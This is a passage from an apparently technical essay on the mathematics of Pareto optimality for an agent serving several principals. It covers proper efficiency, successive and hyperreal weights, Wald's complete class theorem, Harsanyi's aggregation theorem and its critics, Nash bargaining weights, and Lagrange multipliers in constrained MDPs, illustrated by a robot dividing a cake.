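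As Che and colleagues point out, every efficient point of the tilted cone has positive weights, so an agent that used only positive weights would miss none of them. But someone who tried to complete the list by adding its limits, which is safe with two principals, would also include K, which is not efficient.

With infinitely many principals, even the theorem of Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell can fail. In an example from Daniilidis and colleagues, each of the other principals can have a utility of √t if principal 1 accepts −t, and the squares of all the utilities must have a finite sum. The point where everybody has zero is efficient, but no positive weights support it, since √t is much larger than t when t is small. There are also no other efficient points nearby to approximate it, because at any small loss t for principal 1, efficiency would require all the others to have √t, and the squares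 of their utilities would then have an infinite sum.

### A limit on the rate of trade-off

The point (1,0) on the disc is efficient, but an agent that stays there refuses Bob large gains to spare Alice tiny losses. Several writers have looked for a stricter notion of efficiency that excludes such points. Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker proposed one based on derivatives in 1951. In *Existence and Density Theorems of Henig Global Proper Efficient Points*, García-Castaño and Melguizo-Padial (2024) say these notions are meant to remove the efficient points that a problem with a single objective cannot satisfactorily characterise.

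Under Arthur Geoffrion's 1968 definition, applied to two principals, an efficient pair is *properly efficient* if, for some number M, no move to another achievable pair gains one principal more than M times what the other loses. M can be large, but it must be the same for all moves.

At (1,0) there is no such M. A move to (0.8,0.6) gives principal 2 a gain of 0.6 for a loss of 0.2 to principal 1, a rate of 3. A move to (0.98,0.199) has a rate of about 10, and a move to (0.9998,0.02) a rate of about 100. The point (0.8,0.6) maximises the weighted sum with weights in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6, so one principal's weighted gain from a move cannot exceed the other's weighted loss, and no move from this point has a rate above 4/3. The same reasoning applies to any maximiser for positive weights, with M equal to the larger weight divided by the smaller.

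If the achievable set is convex, the converse also holds. Suppose M bounds the rates at an efficient pair u, and choose a positive number d below 1/M. Then no achievable pair is better than u, even in the wider sense of the previous proof, where a principal may lose up to d times the other's gain. A line therefore separates the achievable set from the pairs that are better in this sense. Some of those pairs give principal 1 a gain of 1 and principal 2 a loss of almost d, and others do the reverse. The weighted sum at these pairs can't be lower than at u, so w1 ≥ d·w2 and w2 ≥ d·w1, which makes both weights positive. Weidner reports that, in more general settings, Geoffrion's definition agrees with two later ones, by Harold Benson and Mordechai Henig. Henig's is the one that widens the set of improvements.

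On a polytope, every efficient pair is properly efficient. On the quarter disc, every efficient pair is properly efficient except the two ends of the frontier. Weidner also gives a set that has efficient pairs but no properly efficient ones. For maximisation, it consists of the pairs (t,1/t) for every positive t and everything they dominate. In a move from (1,1) to (0.01,100), principal 2 gains 99 and principal 1 loses only 0.99. The ratio of gain to loss grows without limit as t approaches 0. These unbounded ratios come from moves to distant pairs, whereas on the disc they come from moves to nearby ones. The set is neither convex nor bounded, and no weighted sum with nonnegative weights has a maximum on it.

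Geoffrion's definition is still in use. *Pareto Optimality Under Nondegeneracy at Infinity* (Jiao, Lee and Pham, 2026) applies it to a class of problems with polynomial objectives and possibly unbounded sets of choices, and establishes when these problems have efficient and properly efficient solutions.

Proper efficiency seems a reasonable requirement for two principals choosing a policy. An agent that refuses every exchange rate, however good, treats one principal's smallest loss as more important than anything that could happen to the other. But Pareto optimality alone allows such a policy, so an exact account of the Pareto-optimal pairs has to include it.

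### Weights in successive rounds

In the example with cake and tea, no weighted sum has the efficient pair (1,1) as its only maximiser. Similar pairs can arise in sequential problems with infinitely many states. In *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs*, Verscht, Mertens and colleagues (2026) use weighted sums to construct strategies for such problems, and warn that some Pareto-optimal corners are never the only maximiser, whatever the weights.

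In 2020, Che and colleagues proposed a remedy that uses several weighted sums in turn. The first round keeps only the pairs that maximise a sum with nonnegative weights. The second keeps only the remaining pairs that maximise a second weighted sum, and so on. In the last round, all weights must be positive. On any closed convex set, a point is Pareto-optimal if and only if it survives such a sequence, and the sequence never needs more rounds than there are people.

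For cake and tea, the first round uses the weights (1,0) and keeps every pair in which Alice gets the whole cake. The second round can use equal weights. Alice's utility is the same for all the remaining pairs, so the weighted sum is largest where Bob's utility is largest, and only (1,1) remains. The same two rounds select (30,5) in the problem with the biscuit.

Any surviving pair is Pareto-optimal. If another pair dominated it, that pair would score at least as much in every round and so would also reach the last one, where all weights are positive and it would score strictly more. For two principals, the converse also holds. A Pareto-optimal pair maximises some sum with nonnegative weights. If both weights are positive, one round is enough. If principal 1 has all the weight, the first round keeps every pair that is best for principal 1. The Pareto-optimal pair is the best of these for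 principal 2, so it survives the second round.

The proof is harder with more people because the successive weights provided by a known theorem in convex geometry, which isolate the smallest flat piece of the boundary around a point, may include negative ones. Che and colleagues remove the negative weights by adding a large multiple of the previous round's weights to each new set. All survivors of the previous round have the same score under its weights, so this does not change their order.

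With two principals, principal 1 can choose first and principal 2 can then choose among the options principal 1 considers best. With three people, dividing them into groups that choose one after another does not always work. Che and colleagues construct a convex set in which the efficient point (1/2,1/2,−1/2) remains after a first round with weights (1,1,0) but is eliminated if the second round counts only the third person. It remains if the second round uses weights (2,1,1), which count the first two people again.

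The 2020 paper also turns the rounds into a single function, the smallest of several weighted sums, each measured from its value at the chosen point. For (30,5), one such function is the smaller of x − 30 and x + y − 35. It is 0 at (30,5), −5 at (30,0) and −10 at (20,20), and no achievable pair has a higher value than (30,5). However, writing down the function requires knowing the pair first, so it does not help to find efficient pairs.

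The paper changed considerably before it appeared in *Econometrica* as Che, Kim and colleagues (2024), *“Near” weighted utilitarian characterizations of Pareto optima*. The published version keeps the result about rounds, with the explicit condition that the group of people with positive weights grows in every round until it includes everybody. The main theorem now includes a second characterisation, in which a single weighted sum is enough if the weights may be hyperreal. Hyperreal numbers include infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than every positive real number.

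In the cake-and-tea example, let Alice's weight be 1 and Bob's an infinitesimal e. Giving Bob a share s of the cake lowers Alice's term in the weighted sum by s and raises Bob's by e·√s, which is less than s for every positive real s. Giving him the tea raises his term by e and leaves hers unchanged, so the best pair is (1,1).

Che and colleagues also derive the new rankings from axioms. Ordinary weighted sums satisfy a continuity axiom, which requires the ranking to withstand small changes in everybody's utilities and so rules out a weight infinitely smaller than another. The published article keeps the other axioms but requires only that the ranking withstand small changes in some people's utilities. The condition under which positive weights yield every Pareto optimum was a theorem in the main text in 2020 and is now in the supplement.

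For two principals, the following weights match each notion of optimality exactly.

| Notion of optimality | Shape of the achievable set | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly Pareto-optimal | Convex | Nonnegative |
| Pareto-optimal | Closed and strictly convex | Nonnegative |
| Pareto-optimal | Polytope | Both positive |
| Pareto-optimal | Closed and convex | Both positive, or all weight on one principal and then a second round with both positive |
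| Properly efficient | Convex | Both positive |

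## The same weights as prior probabilities and as welfare weights: Wald and Harsanyi

Two nonnegative weights that add up to 1 can also serve as probabilities. The statistician Abraham Wald used weights this way in the 1940s to compare procedures for drawing conclusions from data. In his problem, one decision maker faces several possible states of the world, and the weights are the probabilities of those states. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi used weights to add up the utilities of different people. His theorem assumes a ranking of all lotteries, which Wald's theorem and the result about the frontier do not.

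### States of the world in place of principals

Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, considers an experimenter who must make a decision without knowing which of several probability distributions (states) produces her data. A procedure specifies what she observes and which decision she takes after each possible sample, and it may randomise. Its *risk* in a given state is the expected loss if that state is true, including the cost of the observations. A procedure has one risk for each state, just as a policy has one expected utility for each principal. Wald calls a procedure *admissible* if no other procedure has a lower risk in some state and at most the same risk in all the others. If we treat the negative of each risk as one principal's expected utility, this is the definition of Pareto optimality.

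The weights become a *prior*, which gives each state a probability before the data arrive. A procedure that minimises the average risk under some prior is a *Bayes solution*.

One of Wald's examples has two states and two independent draws, each 0 or 1. The probability of a 1 is 1/3 in state 1 and 2/3 in state 2. The experimenter sees both draws and names a state. Her loss is 1 if she is wrong and 0 if she is right, so her risk is the probability of an error. Two 0s have probability 4/9 in state 1 and 1/9 in state 2, and two 1s have the reverse probabilities. One 0 and one 1, in either order, have probability 4/9 in both states. Four procedures form the corners of the frontier.

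| Procedure | Risk in state 1 | Risk in state 2 | Best if the prior probability of state 1 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always name state 1 | 0 | 1 | 4/5 or more |
| Name state 2 only after two 1s | 1/9 | 5/9 | Between 1/2 and 4/5 |
| Name state 2 after at least one 1 | 5/9 | 1/9 | Between 1/5 and 1/2 |
| Always name state 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/5 or less |

Because low risks are good, the frontier is now the lower-left edge of the polygon. One can find the last column by comparing neighbouring corners, as in the cake problem, or by working through the samples one at a time. Suppose state 1 has prior probability 4/5, so the odds are 4 to 1 in its favour. Two 1s are four times as likely in state 2 as in state 1, so after seeing them the experimenter considers the two states equally likely, and both answers are equally good. Wald shows that a procedure is a Bayes solution exactly when, after every sample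 that can occur under the prior, it picks a decision with the lowest expected loss given that sample.

At a prior of 1/2, the two middle procedures tie, and so do all mixtures of them. Among these Wald finds a *minimax* procedure, one whose highest risk in any state is as low as possible. The experimenter tosses a fair coin whenever the two draws disagree, which gives a risk of 1/3 in both states. Ignoring the second draw would give the same risks. Like the fairest rule in Viviano and Bradic's treatment problem, the minimax procedure lies between the endpoints of an edge of the frontier, so no prior makes it the only optimal procedure.

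### The complete class theorem

A class of procedures is *complete* if, for every procedure outside it, some procedure inside it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Wald credits this concept to Erich Lehmann, who found the first such class for a special testing problem. Wald then gave a general result in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947), and his 1950 book includes a version for finite problems. If there are finitely many states and decisions, the number of observations is fixed, and the experimenter may randomise, then the Bayes solutions form a complete class. Every admissible procedure is therefore a Bayes solution for some prior.

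The proof from convex geometry works here too. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) uses a separating hyperplane to find the prior. Wald instead used the theory of games, treating the choice of procedure as a game between the experimenter and Nature, who picks the true state. His argument starts with a procedure d that is not a Bayes solution and subtracts d's risk from the loss in each state, so that d has an adjusted risk of zero everywhere. Wald's extension of John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that the adjusted problem has a minimax procedure and that this procedure is a Bayes solution for some prior. Its highest adjusted risk cannot exceed zero, since d already achieves zero, so it is at least as good as d in every state. If the two had the same risk in every state, d would also be a Bayes solution, so the minimax procedure must be strictly better than d in at least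 one state.

For example, an experimenter who ignores the data and tosses a coin has a risk of 1/2 in both states. Subtracting 1/2 from the losses leads to the procedure with risks of 1/3, which dominates the coin toss.

As with principals, a Bayes solution is admissible if all the weights are positive, but may not be if some are zero. Suppose that state 1 never produces the observation 1, and that the prior gives state 1 probability 1. Always naming state 1 is then a Bayes solution, but it is inadmissible, because naming state 2 whenever a 1 appears has the same risk in state 1 and a much lower risk in state 2. When the number of possible samples is also finite, the risks form a polytope, and every admissible procedure is a Bayes solution for some prior that gives every state positive probability.

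For two states and two decisions, Wald's theorem complements a result by Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. They considered tests that choose between the states according to whether the ratio of the sample's probabilities in the two states exceeds a threshold, and showed that any such test with a finite, positive threshold is admissible. Wald points out that his theorem provides a converse, since the Bayes solutions are exactly the tests of this form. Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*, covers finite numbers of distributions and decisions and appears in the proceedings of the Berkeley symposium where Arrow presented his work on Pareto optimality.

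With infinitely many states, some admissible procedures are not Bayes solutions for any ordinary prior. A standard example is estimating the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 from a single observation x, under squared-error loss. If the prior for the mean is normal with mean 0 and variance v, the best estimate is x·v/(v + 1), which approaches x as v grows. The estimate x is admissible, but no ordinary prior makes it a Bayes solution. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) states the general result, under compactness and continuity conditions, in terms of Bayes solutions and their limits. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) avoids limits by allowing priors that give some states an infinitesimal probability. Every admissible procedure in a convex set of procedures is then a Bayes solution for a prior that is positive in every state. Che and colleagues similarly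 allowed the welfare weights on people to be hyperreal.

Wald thought that in many problems one cannot assume a prior exists, and that where one does, the experimenter usually does not know it. He studied Bayes solutions mainly because they helped him prove other results, and he did not claim that the experimenter believes the prior.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Economists who had given up on adding utilities still needed a way to judge social states. Abram Bergson had proposed a *social welfare function* that could take any mathematical form, and most economists required only that it increase with each person's utility. Harsanyi showed in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) that assumptions about choice under risk narrow the form to a weighted sum of those utilities.

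Harsanyi has three axioms. Each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy the conditions for expected utility, which he took from Jacob Marschak. The group's preferences among the same lotteries satisfy them too. If everybody is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group (*Pareto indifference*). By the group's preferences, Harsanyi means some individual's value judgements about what is best for society, so the axioms do not require a group mind.

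For two people, the argument goes like this. Each lottery gives the two people a pair of expected utilities (x,y). If two lotteries give the same pair, both people are indifferent between them, and by Pareto indifference so is the group. The group's expected utility therefore depends only on the pair, and we can write it as f(x,y). Now mix two lotteries with pairs z and z′. The mixture's pair is their weighted average, and because the group also follows expected utility theory, the same is true of its expected utility:

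f(p·z + (1 − p)·z′) = p·f(z) + (1 − p)·f(z′).

If the pairs fill an area of the plane, this equation forces f to have the form

f(x,y) = w1·x + w2·y + c.

Three lotteries whose pairs form a triangle give three equations, one for each corner, which determine the three constants. The formula then holds throughout the triangle, because every point in it is a weighted average of the corners. If a pair z lies outside the triangle, the segment from z to a point m in the triangle's interior contains another point n of the triangle. Since n is a mixture of z and m, the values of f at n and m determine its value at z, so the formula holds there too.

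Suppose that the group values giving Alice the whole cake at 18, cutting it at 20 and giving Bob the whole cake at 12. The equations are 30·w1 + c = 18, 20·w1 + 20·w2 + c = 20 and 30·w2 + c = 12, so the weights are 0.6 for Alice and 0.4 for Bob, and c is 0. With only these three outcomes, Pareto indifference doesn't restrict the group's values, because no two different lotteries give Alice and Bob the same pair of expected utilities. Any three values would lead to some weights. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) makes the general point that when people's preferences are diverse enough, a linear combination of their utilities can represent any group preference that fits expected utility theory. The axiom can restrict the group's values when there are more outcomes. Suppose the robot can also sell the cake and buy each of them a gift worth 15. Both are indifferent between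 the gifts and a fair coin toss for the whole cake, so the group must value the gifts at 15, the average of 18 and 12.

Pareto indifference allows negative weights. A group that values the three divisions of the cake at 20, 10 and 20 satisfies all the axioms, with weights of −1 for both people and c = 50. This group prefers tossing a coin for the whole cake to cutting it, although Alice and Bob would both rather cut it.

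Stronger Pareto conditions exclude such groups. If the pairs again fill an area, small moves in every direction are possible from any pair in its interior.

- If the group must prefer whatever everybody strictly prefers, then every small move that raises both utilities must raise the weighted sum. Neither weight can be negative, and they cannot both be zero.
- If the group must also prefer a lottery when one person strictly prefers it and nobody objects, then raising one person's utility alone must raise the sum, so both weights are positive.

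*Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* points out that Harsanyi's own theorem uses the indifference condition, and a footnote suggests adding the strong condition to rule out negative weights. *Measure of Morality* (2025) assumes that every combination of utilities occurs in some social state, so the pairs fill the whole space. It also considers an impartial group, which is indifferent when people exchange utility levels. All weights must then be equal, because the group is indifferent between one unit of utility for Alice and one for Bob.

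*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* reports a mistake in Harsanyi's original proof, but later writers, including Border in 1985, have proved the theorem. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if a group violates the Pareto condition only slightly, its ranking is still close to a weighted sum.

### One set of weights or a different set for each problem

The frontier result takes an efficient policy in a particular problem and finds weights for which that policy maximises the weighted sum of expected utilities. Another problem may require other weights. Harsanyi starts with the group's ranking of all lotteries and finds one set of weights that represents the whole ranking. In the plane of expected utilities, the frontier result gives one line that touches the achievable set at the policy's point. Under Harsanyi's theorem, all the group's indifference curves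 are parallel straight lines, whatever the shape of the achievable set.

An agent can choose a Pareto-optimal policy in every problem without using the same weights in all of them. Suppose it always picks the Pareto-optimal policy that gives Alice and Bob equal expected utility. If it can randomise between utilities of (30,0) and (0,15) for Alice and Bob, it chooses (10,10), which maximises the weighted sum only if the weights are 1/3 for Alice and 2/3 for Bob. If it can instead randomise between (15,0) and (0,30), it again chooses (10,10), but the weights must be 2/3 for Alice and 1/3 for Bob.

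Harsanyi's axioms exclude an agent that ranks policies by the lower of the two expected utilities, as the agent here might. In the first problem, such an agent is indifferent between (30,0) and (0,15), because the lower expected utility is 0 in both, but it strictly prefers some mixtures of them to either one. This violates independence, which requires a mixture of two equally good lotteries to be as good as each of them.

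A statistician who always uses a minimax procedure is in a similar position. In another of Wald's examples, the mean of a normal distribution with variance 4 is −1, 0 or 1, and the statistician has four observations. The prior that supports the minimax procedure gives 0 a probability of 0.593 and gives −1 and 1 a probability of 0.203 each. With no observations, it would give each value a probability of 1/3. The prior therefore depends on the experiment, whereas someone who ranked all procedures by expected loss under her own beliefs would use the same prior in both cases.

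*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) describes Harsanyi's weights as context-free because they are the same in every state and for every policy. They are still specific to one set of individual preferences. Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, classifies the theorem as a single-profile result, so the axioms do not require Alice's weight to stay the same if her tastes change. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, and Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that it does not extend to cases where they disagree.

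The difference matters when people apply the theorem to machines. A forum post, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, concludes that an AI acting for many people must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights. This follows if the AI has a complete ranking of all lotteries that satisfies the expected utility axioms, but efficiency alone does not require the AI to have such a ranking.

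### The fair coin toss

Suppose the robot has no knife, so either Alice or Bob must get the whole cake. With equal weights, giving it to either of them scores 15, and so does tossing a fair coin. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected that the coin toss is better because it gives both people a chance. He accepted the axioms of expected utility for an individual's choices but rejected the independence axiom for society's. A group that multiplied the two expected utilities would also prefer the coin toss, since its product is 15 × 15 = 225, while giving the cake to either person outright yields 30 × 0 = 0.

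Harsanyi (1978) defends the *sure-thing principle*, a relative of independence, as an absolutely compelling requirement for serious policy decisions. The principle says that one option cannot be better than another overall if it is no better however the uncertainty turns out. Whichever way the coin lands, Alice or Bob gets the cake, and the group considers those outcomes equally good, so tossing the coin cannot be better than giving the cake to one of them outright. A group that prefers tossing also faces a problem after the toss. Once the coin has favoured Alice, the group must again choose between handing her the cake and tossing a coin, and if it thinks tossing is better, it should toss again.

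Diamond's supporters can answer that the second toss is different because Bob has already had his chance. But then how Bob lost is part of the outcome, and a weighted sum can include it. If losing a fair toss is worth 3 to either of them, and losing without one is worth 0, the toss gives each of them an expected 16.5, which is more than 15. This defence of the weighted sum works only if Alice and Bob themselves care about the procedure. If they don't, and the toss is still fairer, Diamond's objection remains, and we have to decide whether fairness to people can matter when it makes no difference to them.

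Diamond's objection does not affect the frontier result. Without a knife, the frontier is the straight line from (30,0) to (0,30), and with equal weights the fair coin toss has the same weighted sum as every other lottery on it. The principals can therefore require the robot to toss a coin without giving up efficiency, though they need a reason other than the weighted sum to do so.

### Does the theorem support utilitarianism?

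Harsanyi thought his theorem supported utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise the sum of people's well-being. The economist Amartya Sen disagreed. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), Sen called the theorem "primarily a representation theorem" in 1986. The theorem's utilities represent each person's preferences among lotteries, and they may not measure how well off anybody is.

In the cake example, suppose each half of the cake adds 10 to a person's well-being, and the second half adds less utility than the first only because Alice and Bob dislike risk. Total well-being is 20 however the robot divides the cake, so a utilitarian has no reason to prefer one division to another. But the equally weighted sum of utilities is 40 if the robot cuts the cake and 30 if it does not. Both rankings satisfy expected utility theory, and Harsanyi's axioms do not determine which numbers measure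 well-being.

Harsanyi's defenders can reply that preferences among lotteries are evidence of how much things matter to people. If Alice will accept a one-in-three risk of getting no cake for a chance at a whole one instead of a half, that is some evidence of how much more the whole cake is worth to her. The reply is strongest if there is no independent way to measure well-being, since it is then unclear what the utility numbers could be failing to measure. But Harsanyi himself acknowledged that two people can have identical preferences among lotteries and still differ in their levels of utility.

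Fleurbaey and Mongin suggest that the debate depended partly on people's prior views. Economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to accept Sen's criticism without examining it further, while those who worked with utilitarian models made little effort to answer it. Weymark's 1991 survey made the criticism better known. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark traces the disagreement to whether expected utility theory is ordinal, meaning that the utilities carry no information beyond the ranking of lotteries. He accepts that John Broome and Mathias Risse identified a feature of the theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he does not think their proposal gives Harsanyi the normative support he needs.

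The dispute does not affect Pareto optimality, which uses only each principal's ranking of the policies.

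## What a weight means, and how to reach a chosen point

A robot that always gives Alice the whole cake is efficient, because every other policy gives her less than 30. Similarly, Critch notes that a machine that serves one nation without regard for a second is Pareto-optimal, but the two nations would be unlikely to agree to build it. The separating-line theorem guarantees that every efficient pair has weights, but gives no reason to prefer one efficient pair to another. The principals have to choose the weights themselves, or choose a pair in some other way and accept the weights that come with it.

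### Weights and units

Suppose we multiply all of Alice's utilities by 10. Her preferences among lotteries stay the same, but the robot's three options now yield (300,0), (200,20) and (0,30). With equal weights they score 150, 110 and 15, so the robot gives Alice the whole cake instead of cutting it as before. Dividing Alice's weight relative to Bob's by 10 restores the old policy. With weights of 1/11 for her and 10/11 for Bob, the options score about 27.3, 36.4 and 27.3, so the robot cuts the cake again. Adding a constant to Alice's utilities doesn't affect the robot's choice, because it changes every policy's score by the same amount.

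Equal weights are therefore neutral only if somebody has already decided how Alice's unit compares with Bob's. One common convention sets each principal's worst available outcome to 0 and the best to 1. In the cake problem, with equal weights, giving Alice the whole cake then scores 1/2 and cutting it scores 2/3. If we add an outcome worth 90 to Bob and nothing to Alice, half a cake drops from 2/3 to 2/9 on Bob's scale. Cutting the cake then scores only 4/9, less than giving it all to Alice, although neither option has changed.

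Once the units are fixed, the ratio w1/w2 is the number of units of Bob's utility that the robot treats as worth one unit of Alice's. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the robot takes 1 unit from Alice only if Bob gains at least 2. All the policies on the edge from (20,20) to (30,0) tie under these weights because the rate of exchange along that edge is also 2. Along the other edge the rate is 1/2, so the robot stays at the corner (20,20) when w1/w2 is between 1/2 and 2.

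### A floor for one principal

The principals may find it easier to agree on a guaranteed minimum for one of them than on a rate of exchange between their utilities. Suppose they instruct the robot to maximise Alice's expected utility among the policies that give Bob at least t. If t is between 0 and 20, the most Alice can get is 30 − t/2, and if t is between 20 and 30, it is 60 − 2t. Each extra unit for Bob lowers hers by 1/2 in the first range and by 2 in the second. This rate is the *Lagrange multiplier* of the constraint on Bob's expected utility, and it equals w2/w1.

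To see why, let (x\*,t) be a solution in which Bob gets exactly his floor, and suppose that some other policy would give him more than t. No achievable pair is strictly better for both principals, since it would meet the floor and give Alice more than x\*. The pair is therefore weakly Pareto-optimal and maximises some weighted sum. Alice's weight in that sum cannot be zero, because the pair would then be the best one for Bob, and no policy could give him more than t. So we can divide by w1, and for every achievable pair (x,y)

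x + (w2/w1)·(y − t) ≤ x\*.

The left-hand side, called the *Lagrangian*, is Alice's expected utility plus λ for every unit by which Bob's exceeds his floor t, or minus λ for every unit by which it falls short. When λ = w2/w1, no policy gives it a value above x\*. Raising the floor by one unit therefore lowers Alice's maximum expected utility by at least λ, since any pair with y ≥ t + 1 has x ≤ x\* − λ.

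The proof requires a policy that exceeds the floor, an assumption known as Slater's condition. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) makes the same assumption for several agents that learn together under many constraints.

If the multiplier is positive, both weights are positive and the solution is efficient. If it is zero, the solution may be inefficient. When the robot can add a biscuit for Bob, a floor of 3 on Bob's utility does not lower Alice's utility, and every pair from (30,3) to (30,5) satisfies the instruction. The robot then needs a second round of maximisation to reach (30,5).

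Engineers use floors of this kind in *constrained Markov decision processes*. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice with states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward at each step. The constrained version has several rewards. The agent maximises the total of one and keeps the totals of the others within set limits, as when a robot learns to run without putting too much torque on its joints. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) takes this formulation from Eitan Altman's 1999 work. Fixing the multipliers replaces the limits with a single reward, the main one plus each of the others times its multiplier. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) describes the multipliers as "conversion factors" between the rewards. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* proves that, under suitable conditions,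 the linear programme for the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value, so the best multipliers give the correct value. They need not give a correct policy, and the cake problem will show why.

### Weights from a bargain

The policies the principals can agree on also depend on what each would get without an agreement. Critch calls this the best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA), a term negotiators use. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, starts from the pair of utilities that the two would get without cooperating, and selects the achievable pair that maximises the product of their gains over it.

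Nash derives the product from three conditions, for a convex, closed and bounded set of pairs.

- No achievable pair is strictly better for both than the chosen one.
- If the set is symmetric between the two bargainers, they gain equally.
- If some options disappear but the chosen pair remains available, it remains the choice.

The proof also yields the weights. Set both utilities to 0 at the disagreement point, and choose the units so that the pair with the highest product becomes (1,1). No achievable pair can then have a total above 2. If (a,b) did, a mixture that moved a small fraction e of the way from (1,1) to (a,b) would have the product

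1 + e·(a + b − 2) + e²·(a − 1)·(b − 1),

which exceeds 1 when e is small enough. The line x + y = 2 therefore supports the set at (1,1). Nash encloses the set in a large square that lies below this line and is symmetric between the bargainers. In the square, the first two conditions select (1,1), and the third condition carries the choice over to the original set.

The weights are equal in the rescaled units and proportional to 1/g1 and 1/g2 in the original units, where the gains are g1 and g2. If we multiply Alice's utilities by 10, her gain grows tenfold and her implied weight falls to a tenth, so the policy stays the same and we don't have to decide how to compare the two scales.

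One of Nash's examples is a barter between Bill and Jack, who own nine objects between them and have no money. The product of their gains is highest when Bill gives Jack his book, whip, ball and bat and keeps his box, and Jack gives Bill his pen, toy and knife and keeps his hat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the weights are 5/17 for Bill and 12/17 for Jack. Maximising the weighted sum assigns each object to the person for whom its weighted utility is higher. The knife is worth 6 to Bill and 2 to Jack, or 30/17 against 24/17 once weighted, so Bill gets it. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, or 10/17 against 12/17, so Jack gets it. The other seven objects also go to the same person as in the bargain. This outcome is a corner of the frontier and the only one that maximises the sum with these weights.

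In the cake example, suppose first that neither principal gets anything without a deal. The highest product of gains is 20 × 20 = 400, so the robot cuts the cake, and the implied weights are equal. Now suppose Bob has an even chance of getting the whole cake on his own, so the disagreement point is (0,15). On the line x + 2y = 60, the product of gains is (60 − 2y)·(y − 15), which is highest at y = 22.5. The chosen pair is therefore (15,22.5), with a product of 112.5, compared with 100 for cutting the cake. Alice gains 15 and Bob gains 7.5, so the implied weights are 1/3 for Alice and 2/3 for Bob.

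The quality of the answer depends on the fallbacks used. If Bob's fallback is d and Alice's is 0, the robot cuts the cake as long as d is at most 10. Above 10, Bob gets 15 + d/2 and Alice gets 30 − d, so each further unit Bob can claim as his fallback raises his payoff by half a unit and lowers Alice's by one. A player may therefore exaggerate her fallback to get a higher weight, which Critch lists among the unsolved problems of his approach.

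One can also question the third condition. If the disagreement point is again (0,0) but the robot can no longer give Alice the whole cake, Nash's rule still has it cut the cake. Alice then gets the most that any remaining option could give her, while Bob gets 20 out of a possible 30 and might reasonably ask for more. Nash's defence is that if two rational people would accept a bargain as fair when more bargains were possible, they should be willing to rule out some of the others beforehand.

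The rule also assumes that the bargainers are equally skilled. A generalised version raises each person's gain to an exponent that represents their bargaining power, with the exponents adding up to 1. Che and colleagues show that an efficient pair with positive weights is a solution to this version if each person's bargaining power is proportional to their weight times their gain. With the disagreement point (0,0), the pair (25,10) has weights of 2/3 and 1/3, so Alice and Bob would reach it if her bargaining power were 5/6 and his 1/6. Any such pair can therefore be justified by some division of bargaining power, so choosing between efficient policies amounts to choosing between divisions of power.

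Takashi Negishi (1960) connected the weights to what people own. In a competitive market, each person can buy only what their initial endowment pays for. Under standard assumptions, the resulting allocation maximises a weighted sum of utilities in which each person's weight is the reciprocal of their marginal utility of income. If Alice owns 64 per cent of a cake that the robot can cut anywhere, there is nothing to trade, and weights of 4/7 for her and 3/7 for Bob leave her with that share. Negishi weights therefore reproduce the existing distribution of wealth and are no fairer than that distribution.

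### Reaching a point inside an edge

With weights of 1/3 for Alice and 2/3 for Bob, the bargain (15,22.5) scores 20, as does every other pair on the edge from (20,20) to (0,30). A robot that maximises this sum may therefore cut the cake every time, or give Bob the whole cake and leave Alice with no gain. Critch notes that choosing weights only selects a facet of the frontier, here an edge, and that some points on it may be worse for a player than her fallback. If Alice could get 10 on her own, every point on the edge past (10,25) towards (0,30) would leave her worse off than no agreement, yet these points also score 20.

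Adjusting the weights does not help, because the policy jumps from one end of the edge to the other as Alice's weight passes 1/3, and no other weight selects a point in between. In another of Nash's examples, the bargainers can pay each other and utility is proportional to money, so the frontier is a single straight edge. With equal weights, every point on that edge has the same weighted sum, but the product of the bargainers' gains is largest at only one point, where both make the same profit.

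*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a result that resembles these jumps. It trained agents to reach a goal while avoiding lava and saving battery power, with fixed lava-penalty weights ranging from 0 to 1. When the penalties entered the reward directly, even the smallest nonzero weight, 0.01, brought lava visits close to their minimum. But when the learning algorithm combined the penalties differently and the battery penalty was also active, agents visited the lava more often at weights up to 0.5. The training method therefore accounts for some of the effect, and the shape of the frontier may not be the main cause.

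The same ties occur at the best multiplier for a floor. In an example from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, an agent in the left state can stay there or move right, and in the right state it can only stay. Staying left earns nothing, staying right earns 1 of each of two rewards, and moving right earns 1 of the first reward and −1 of the second. Suppose only the first step counts, the agent starts on the left with probability 3/4, and the expected second reward must be at least 0. If the agent moves with probability m, its expected rewards are 1/4 + 3m/4 and 1/4 − 3m/4, so the best m is 1/3. The best multiplier on the second reward is 1, which makes the weighted total 1/2 for every m. The agent always moves if the multiplier is smaller and never moves if it is larger.

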